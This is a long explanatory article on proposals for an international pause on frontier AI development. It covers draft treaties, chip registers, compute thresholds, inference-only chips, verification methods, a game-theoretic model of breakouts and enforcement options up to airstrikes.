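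Sixteen H100s is a low limit. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s, the generation after the H100, counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so a single machine would have to go on the register. Scher and colleagues chose the number because very few private individuals own that much hardware and because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. An owner couldn't avoid registration by splitting a large cluster into small ones, because the limit also covers separate groups of chips that share a fast connection or work on the same task.

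Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking down even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Ten thousand hidden H100s can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

They also reject a purely voluntary register because some owners would refuse to take part, and China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

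### Moving chips to monitored sites

All registered clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their private owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would then use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could report chips as scrap and keep using them.

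Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, whereas running a model requires much less communication. If inspectors replaced the fast cables in a data centre with slow ones, its chips could still run existing models but could hardly train a large new one. If no method could make inspectors certain enough about how a site's chips were being used, those chips would have to stay switched off.

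This is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared that would gather chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think gathering the chips is necessary because current chips lack secure ways to report what they are doing. They cite an estimate that good reporting mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. Fitting such mechanisms to existing hardware might take another year or two once every chip was on the register. Owners could then keep their chips wherever they liked.

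The 120 days look optimistic. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are, but chips from thousands of small sites would have to be housed elsewhere, and even fast builders take more than a year to finish a large data centre. Many of those chips would probably have to stay off until there was space for them. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, bringing clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under control within 10 days and those above 10,000 within another 30. That would cover the most dangerous sites first, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

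### Tracking new production

An international pause would need to address new chips from the start. If the world's stock doubles every nine months, it grows by more than a third in 120 days.

Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared facility. They would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

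Members could normally buy chips from each other, but each sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The rule for machines would be stricter because chips are out of date within a few years, while a country that joined the agreement, built up a chip industry and then left could keep producing chips for much longer. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines, which would give them a reason to join.

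The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Without a limit, factories might keep adding to the stock during the pause, and any country that left the agreement could then train a far larger model than anyone had before. Scher and colleagues would set the limit high enough to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth.

### Which training runs would the draft allow?

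The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they take. Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It may start only when an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved in writing. Above 10²⁴, the draft forbids training.

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of them are open-weight, so governments can't stop people from using them but can try to prevent major improvements to them.

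If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the rules would apply as follows.

| Training run | Operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital trains a model to read scans on 8 H100s for a week | 5 × 10²¹ | Free |
| A university trains a small language model on 64 H100s for ten days | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| A company trains a new model on 1,000 H100s for two days | 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
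| The company instead gives an older chatbot two days of further training on the same chips | 2 × 10²³ | Forbidden |
| The company trains a new model on 1,000 H100s for 100 days | 9 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine, safety tests and other uses it judged safe.

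The limits on training and on unregistered clusters fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without registering, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner could therefore skip the approval process for a small run, but training a forbidden new model would be impractical.

The rule for older models is easier to evade. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ operations in 73 days, and together they have enough memory to hold the weights of a large open model. Full training would take several times as much memory, but methods that adjust only part of a model need less and might be enough. The technical body could respond by lowering the limit to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possibility.

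Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, so all of these numbers are guesses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The head of the technical body could therefore change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. A change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

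### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the limit would have to drop that far in 14 months. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

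Their draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on ways of training a model across scattered computers, and on better AI chips or ways of making them, since more efficient chips would be easier to hide. Researchers could continue working on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis.

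The technical body would decide which restricted research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to its researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so the agencies could identify many of the most important people. But the largest AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

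The United States has restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing better training methods would probably end up in court too, and it would affect many more people.

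It would also be difficult to separate safety research from work on more capable models. One common way to make a chatbot behave well is to have people rate its answers and train it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly for safety, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Under the draft, researchers could freely test and examine existing models, but they would need permission for anything that improved training in general. They also couldn't test their safety methods on models more capable than those already in use. People who think such models are too dangerous to build may accept this, but companies that expect to learn about safety by building them would lose their main way of doing so.

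### Everyday AI and the cost of the draft

People could keep using the versions of ChatGPT and other services that existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips instead. If the chip factories closed as well, a country that broke the agreement might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence. They decided that this extra safety was not clearly worth the loss of existing services.

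Letting people keep using existing models depends on those models being fairly harmless. Barnett's 2026 outline of a similar system also allows the use of today's models, but he adds that if more dangerous ones appeared, governments would have to monitor inference, even on small clusters that could run them. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models could not yet speed up AI research substantially. By August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. A pause that began now might therefore have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

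Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, cost the industry and its investors a great deal, and delay benefits that better models might bring. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and a government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is riskier for freedom, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence.

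### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

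Inference-only chips are possible because training needs some operations that inference doesn't. To adjust a model's weights, a chip first has to work backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Designers can leave out or restrict the operations this calculation requires. They can also build an approved model's weights into the circuits so that nobody can change them.

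Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Chips built for one model already exist but haven't sold widely because developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that problem.

The chips already installed would remain in use until there were enough inference-only chips to replace them. Most of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old, so if a chip lasts five years, most of today's training capacity would still be working in three years. Governments would have to monitor those chips until they wore out, much as in MIRI's draft, or retire them early. Replacing the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $630 billion at that year's H100 price. This overstates the loss, partly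 because the old chips would need replacing eventually anyway.

Once the old chips were gone, the hardwired pause would be harder to break than one that relied on inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its training chips and could start using them within days. Under the hardwired pause, it would first have to make new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take a decade or more in a world without chip factories, but it would take less time under the hardwired pause because the factories would still be making inference chips and could switch back to training chips.

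Inference-only chips could still help someone train a model. Developers already use existing models to write training data, and much of the work in reinforcement learning is producing answers for the computer to score. A developer with many inference-only chips could do these parts legally and would need forbidden chips only to adjust the weights. The chips could also run AI systems that look for better algorithms. Restricting each chip to one approved model would limit the problem, but that model might itself be good at research.

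Everyday AI services would continue and might become cheaper, since a chip designed for one model can run it very efficiently. But fixed weights would also preserve a model's faults. If someone discovered a way to make an approved model help with cyberattacks, its developer couldn't correct the weights and could only filter questions and answers, or replace the chips.

Safety researchers could use what the article in Mint calls scientific preserves, sites under international control where declared projects would have access to training chips. This would give them more freedom than a low limit on training, but someone could also use a preserve with enough chips to train a forbidden model. The article adds that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips, and that companies with approved models could become monopolies unless governments regulated them.

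### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a third design, the Compute Pause Button, which would combine restrictions built into the chips, records of where the chips go, and laws on who may make and buy them. The team included a member of PauseAI and wrote the plan as a research project at AI Safety Camp, a training programme.

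One built-in restriction is offline licensing, which makes a chip stop after a certain amount of work unless its owner enters a new licence with a valid digital signature. A licensing authority would issue licences for permitted work and refuse them for training runs above the limit. Chips could also be limited in how many others they can connect to. Sellers would have to check who their customers were, and an international register would record the chips. Governments would also control exports and limit production.

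Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling, ten times MIRI's. A model like DeepSeek-R1 would then be legal, so safety researchers could work with newly trained models of that size. Experts would track how much compute developers needed to match earlier results on a broad set of tests, and would lower the ceiling whenever that amount fell.

Owners of chips already in use would have to install new firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. PauseAI wants governments to list every company and data centre that has AI chips and get them to update. It thinks licensing through firmware could be ready within a year. If this system worked, chips could stay where they were, and services would continue as long as the licences remained valid.

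Firmware is also the weakest part of the plan. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update it, and that nobody could force them to without knowing where the chips were. Koopmanschap, who worked on both the Compute Pause Button and the later comparison of eight proposals, lists no method in the Compute Pause Button for finding hidden chips. A country with a secret stockpile could keep using the old firmware. The licensing authority would also have a great deal of power, since it could shut down the AI services of a company, a hospital or a whole country by refusing to renew their licences.

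### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were used in the 2026 model of military strikes, published *AI 2040: Plan A* that same year. The plan calls on the United States and China to pause frontier AI research together temporarily while the industry works out how to develop AI safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". He wants the growth that advanced AI could bring, but thinks people have to avoid the risks to enjoy it. Some supporters of faster development have criticised the plan because they don't believe superintelligence would destroy humanity.

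A temporary pause that covered only research would not affect installed chips or everyday services, and it would give safety researchers time to catch up. That makes it easier to accept than a halt of several decades. Its success would depend on what those researchers achieved before it ended. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough, though a pause of that length could reduce the risk substantially.

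The later a pause starts, the more hardware it has to control. If the number of chips doubles every nine months, a pause that began in three years would have to cover about 16 times as many chips as one that began today. Models would be more capable by then, so governments would more often have to monitor inference as well as training. But they would also have had time to develop secure ways for chips to report their activity, and they might have stronger evidence of the danger.

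### What the law already contains

Some laws use the number of operations in a training run to decide which developers must follow extra rules. The table includes two more proposals from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require licences for training runs above 10²⁵ operations and forbid those above 10²⁷.

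| Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s | What happens above this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 hours | Approval and monitoring (MIRI's draft) |
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | Ban (MIRI's draft) |
| 10²⁵ | 4 months | Extra safety duties (EU law); possible ceiling (Compute Pause Button); licence (Miotti, Aguirre) |
| 10²⁶ | 3 years | Safety plans and incident reports (California, New York) |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | Ban (Miotti, Aguirre) |

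The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. As Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, the Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law. A pause would also need a threshold that could be changed as methods improved.

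California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it places further duties on the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

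Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of this state legislation into federal law. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the act would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems, set up a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending, and permanently override state laws. He warns that if the responsible federal official chose not to enforce it, nobody else could. The emergency shutdown power would be the closest thing in American law to a pause button, but it would apply only within the United States.

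Another bill, the Chip Security Act of 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show where they are. One method is to send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. PauseAI says such checks can be accurate to within tens of kilometres. They would help detect smuggling, but they can't show whether a chip is answering questions or training a model, and someone who controls a chip may be able to disable them.

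These laws and bills mostly cover large companies and newly exported chips. A pause would also need a register of the chips already installed, and neither EU law nor American federal law requires owners to provide one.

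## Could cheating on a pause be detected in time?

Inspectors could probably detect a large secret training run if they had a good register of chips and regular access to data centres. It is less certain that they would detect it in time. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, a cheater can advance faster each year, and the other side has less time to react. Verification (checking whether each party is keeping the agreement) would then have to get faster as the pause went on.

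### Counting the chips

Inspection would start with each country's declared list of data centres and chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that a register of owners and locations could be ready in less than a year. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of a site's listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one gap about 95% of the time, however large the site.

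Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone was removing chips. This has a precedent in arms control. American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk from 1988. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection is possible today, but takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most demanding audits, combining short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

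Finding undeclared sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Satellite images don't show whether a data centre contains AI chips. Electricity records don't either, because other industries also use large, steady amounts of power. But a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above ten megawatts at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Inspectors could visit them all even if the true number is now several times higher.

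A government that hid a site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, which would make the size of any single building less informative.

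### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden training. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre reports everything its chips did and inspectors check that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation.

A site's reports of its computing work would have to be very accurate. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and reports on 90 days of work, or 21.6 million chip-hours. MIRI's draft agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of that size takes about 278,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of the total. If inspectors confirmed 95% of the reported work, the remaining 5% would be enough for almost four forbidden runs.

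Inspectors could check the accounts by repeating part of the reported work in another data centre and comparing the results. Both governments would have to trust that data centre with code and weights they might regard as state secrets, and no such data centre exists yet. Inspectors could also record how much power the chips draw during permitted work and look for later changes, but a capable state might be able to make banned work draw power in the same pattern.

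Slowing the connections between groups of chips avoids much of this difficulty, because inspectors don't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think it may be among the most effective methods if governments need verification soon. But it would also restrict some lawful services, such as those that handle video. As a last resort, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would keep confirming that chips they couldn't otherwise check were switched off.

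Better devices could reduce the need for such blunt measures. A sealed box might hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors it, and disable the chip if anyone opened the box. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing a version for existing chips would take one to two years, and that making and installing it would take about another year. Each side would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the design.

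*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that states could start using the human layers with little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical ones until engineers do much more work on them.

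Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The chance would be lower if a single obstacle, such as a small and very loyal staff, could defeat all three.

### Whistleblowers and researchers

A secret project needs staff, and some of them may reveal it. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

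Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at chemical plants. That treaty lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, and governments might be just as reluctant to use strong inspection rights in an AI treaty.

Small-scale research would be the hardest activity to monitor. Many useful experiments need fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He expects criminal penalties to discourage most people, and guesses that forbidden research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. AI agents might replace some of the researchers who stop, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than people.

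The table gives rough estimates of readiness, assuming that governments want the system and let inspectors in.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | Under a year |
| Inspections and chip counts | Whether the declared chips are there | Under a year |
| Cameras and guarded exits | Whether anyone is removing chips | Under two years |
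| Satellite images and power records | Where large undeclared sites might be | Now, but weak for small sites |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can hardly train a large model together | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating reported work | Whether the reports are true | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Monitoring devices beside chips | What the chips are doing | Two to three years |
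| New chips with secure monitoring built in | What the chips are doing | Three to five years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether a secret project exists | Now, with uncertain results |

### What builds up during a pause

If a pause covers only training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. If the stock of chips doubled every nine months, it would grow 16-fold during a three-year pause. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 432-fold (16 × 27). Developers could train a far larger model as soon as the pause ended. This accumulated capacity is called a hardware overhang.

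The real overhang would probably be smaller, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. They would still need chips to serve customers, though, and could switch many of those to training later.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how an overhang speeds up development after the restart. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, looked at the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research.

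After a three-year pause at the start of this period, developers would have 64 times as many chips and could work eight times as fast. The work would then take 3.6 months instead of 18. They would finish in month 39.6 instead of month 18, so the three-year pause would delay them by less than 22 months. Researchers would also have much less time to notice problems between one model and the next.

Developers could avoid the jump by restarting gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, considers an invented scenario in which a laboratory moves its research computing to safety work during a 12-month pause. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if the laboratory afterwards uses only as much compute for research as it would have had without the pause, and lets customers use the rest. It falls to 20% if the laboratory returns to research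 with its full share of the larger stock of compute, but the pause in that version starts six weeks later, which explains part of the small difference.

### If only the leading country pauses

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Let G be the gap between them, a the follower's progress each month from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops and these rates stay constant, the follower catches up after

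T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Copying slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. If the follower starts six months behind and copying gives it about 80% of its initial progress, it needs about 12 months to catch up. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, the corresponding share is 81%.

The AI Futures Project proposed both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, and Gan chose the rates of research and copying to fit them, so the 12 months do not come from evidence about real countries. The model is an explanation of how a six-month lead could take 12 months to close, but it isn't evidence that China would take that long to catch the United States.

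The leader could slow down instead of stopping completely. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed in the model. But a very slow leader would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, and continues safety research, the probability falls to 29%. If both pause, it is 27% after 12 months and 7% after 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the other country's AI harmless, for instance by using its own AI for defence. If both countries' systems remain dangerous until each has finished, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 79% with the 24-month joint pause. A joint pause can last longer than 12 months without either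 country losing its position, but only if both keep to it.

### The shrinking response window

A breakout occurs when a party to a pause secretly resumes forbidden development. The response window is the time a rival has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan treats a follower's breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the leader.

A follower that broke out at the start of a joint pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader, the same as if only the leader had paused. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a later breakout is faster. After two years of compliance, the follower would need only 5.74 months, even though its best model would still be as far behind as on the first day.

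Gan scores each country's possible outcomes to find out how short the window can get before cooperation fails. The scores combine the chance of survival, control over the future, and costs. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other breaks out. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0.

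A country considering a breakout therefore hopes to gain 0.7 over cooperation and risks losing 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery within the window reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If discoveries come at random at an average rate of m a month, and the window is w months long, this requires

1 − e^(−mw) ≥ 0.32, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring lowers each country's score by 27 × m. Neither country will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating rather than racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a breakout. Monitoring can deter a breakout and still be worthwhile for both countries only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

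| Months into the pause | Response window | Slowest average discovery that still deters | Affordable, with a limit of 18 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the two countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough monitoring.

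Deterrence is a low standard in this model, because a country that broke out despite the minimum monitoring needed to deter it would still succeed 68% of the time. A government worried about irrational or badly informed rivals would want better odds. Monitoring with a 90% chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months would cost more than three times what either country is willing to pay in the example.

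### How much to trust the dates

The dates depend heavily on invented inputs. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he assigns to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start.

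It would also help if both countries did as much safety research as the leader and could verify it. The pause would be safer, and each country would have more to lose by ending it. When Gan lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, cooperation extends to month 25.5.

Other changes to the assumptions shorten the agreement or prevent it. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it could overtake the leader in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not start at the assumed monitoring cost. Gan also fixes the follower's window to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If growing compute shortened that window too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

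The world's stock of chips has recently taken longer than six months to double. If the model is fitted to a nine-month doubling time instead, with the same initial lead and catch-up time, cooperation ends at about month 27.

How a decisive breakout is defined matters even more. In Gan's scenario, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final stage first if it restarted after 36 months. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage.

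The scores also assume a less dangerous AI race than the rest of Gan's scenario does. When he uses the scenario's risks, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart could not deter it from breaking out. Safety research makes a race less dangerous as the pause goes on, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower starting risk, cooperation is possible only until month 0.1, because avoiding the race is worth less.

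The figure of 18.9 months therefore shouldn't guide the length of a treaty. The more useful result is that the visible gap between two countries can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks. A longer pause, such as the five-year one in Plan A, would need monitoring that got faster or cheaper, or limits on the growth of compute.

### If chip production stops too

The response window shrinks in Gan's model because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. He finds that halving this growth would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. With no growth, his equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause, so cooperation would no longer fail just because time had passed.

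Stopping production would also prevent the hardware overhang. If factories restarted when the pause ended and the stock then grew at its old rate, developers would need the full 18 months to complete the final stage, so a three-year pause would delay them by three years instead of 22 months. The hardwired pause would have the same advantage.

Better algorithms could still shorten the window. If algorithmic efficiency rose threefold a year and helped research as much as extra chips do, the window would fall below 6.89 months after about 25 months with no new chips. If efficiency rose only 1.3-fold a year, this would take almost ten years. Limits on research therefore matter almost as much as limits on chip production.

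Good chip records would lengthen the window too. Gan assumes that a secret project can use the follower's whole research programme. If inspectors controlled nearly all the chips, a secret project might have only a tenth of the follower's compute and no new chips. By the same equation, the project would take about two years to overtake the leader. But a government could still expel the inspectors and take back all its chips. Other countries would see this immediately and have about 15 months to respond.

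### Are chips harder to control than uranium?

Critics of an AI treaty often argue that chips are much harder to control than nuclear material. Weapons-grade uranium is rare and enriching uranium takes specialised machinery, whereas computers are common in offices, universities and homes. A ban on large clusters of AI chips would also encourage people to develop methods that work on smaller clusters or ordinary servers.

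In some ways, though, AI hardware is easier to control than nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough to make a bomb possible, and that much metal takes up about a litre and a half. A fleet of 100,000 H100s needs around 100 megawatts of power, along with large buildings and cooling equipment. AI chips also wear out within years, while enriched uranium stays usable for longer than any treaty is likely to last. A factory for frontier AI chips would also be much harder to hide than the uranium enrichment sites Iraq concealed.

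Ordinary processors are a poor substitute for AI chips for now. They do much less of the arithmetic AI needs per watt of power, and slow connections between distant sites would hold back training. A frontier training run on scattered servers would take an enormous number of machines. How much these limits would hinder smaller but still dangerous models is unclear, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips out of their analysis.

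The critics are right that the hardware requirement keeps changing. Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, so a treaty can rely on that amount for decades, but the number of chips needed to train a given model falls as methods improve. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s today might need only 10,000 in about one to two years, and satellites are much less reliable for finding runs smaller than that.

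Nuclear inspectors also have a better idea of how quickly they need to detect cheating. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country might need only a little longer to turn it into a weapon. Nobody knows the equivalent period for AI. Gan's response window is an attempt to calculate it, but its length depends on how much a country could do with a short lead.

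The fleets of chips used to train frontier AI are therefore too large to hide easily today, but that may last only a year or two unless governments also slow progress in AI methods. If governments register the chips before then, inspectors will have to search only for the unregistered ones. Otherwise, they may have to look for secret projects small enough to fit in ordinary buildings.

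## Would governments agree to a pause and enforce it?

In late November 2026, governments looked unlikely to agree to a pause soon. The United States and China were holding official talks about AI, but neither had offered to limit it, and President Trump had just rejected global regulation. If the two agreed, they could probably enforce a pause on most other countries. Enforcing it on each other would be much harder, because both have nuclear weapons.

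### The airstrike proposal

Yudkowsky described what enforcement might require in an article for TIME in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just called, in an open letter, for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to keep the ban in force.

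Some opponents have since claimed that he called for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he denies using either word. He says he meant conventional weapons, which states would use only after diplomacy had failed, to protect a ban already working. He considers the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great achievements since 1945 and sees no reason to break it.

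Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a data centre that nobody could inspect, he thinks diplomats should tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders know how that would end for them, but he would go ahead with the strike despite the risk.

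He thinks the threat has to be plain because wars often begin when a government misreads a warning. A threat can't deter a government that doesn't understand it. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language in 1939 as a sign that it would not defend Poland. Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians dispute both accounts.

### What would come before force

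The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats force as a last resort. Members could act on credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would start with trade restrictions, economic sanctions, limits on assets and visa bans, and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, they could disrupt the project with cyber operations, seize its chips or, finally, destroy the hardware. Any such action would have to be proportionate and avoid loss of life as far as possible. Members would promise not to retaliate or treat it as aggression.

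That promise is probably the weakest part. A country outside the agreement would not have made it, and a nuclear-armed member might break it after missiles landed on its territory.

Sanctions may also take too long. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted firm limits in July 2015, more than eight years later. In Gan's model of a pause, the others have six to twelve months to respond to a secret project. Sanctions could work that fast only if they cut off something the project needed immediately, such as chips or the parts to repair them.

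### How much risk of war is acceptable?

Soon after the TIME article, one critic wrote that the airstrike proposal made sense for someone 99% sure that AI would otherwise kill everyone, but was insane for anyone who put the risk below 20%. But whether the proposal makes sense depends on more than the probability of extinction.

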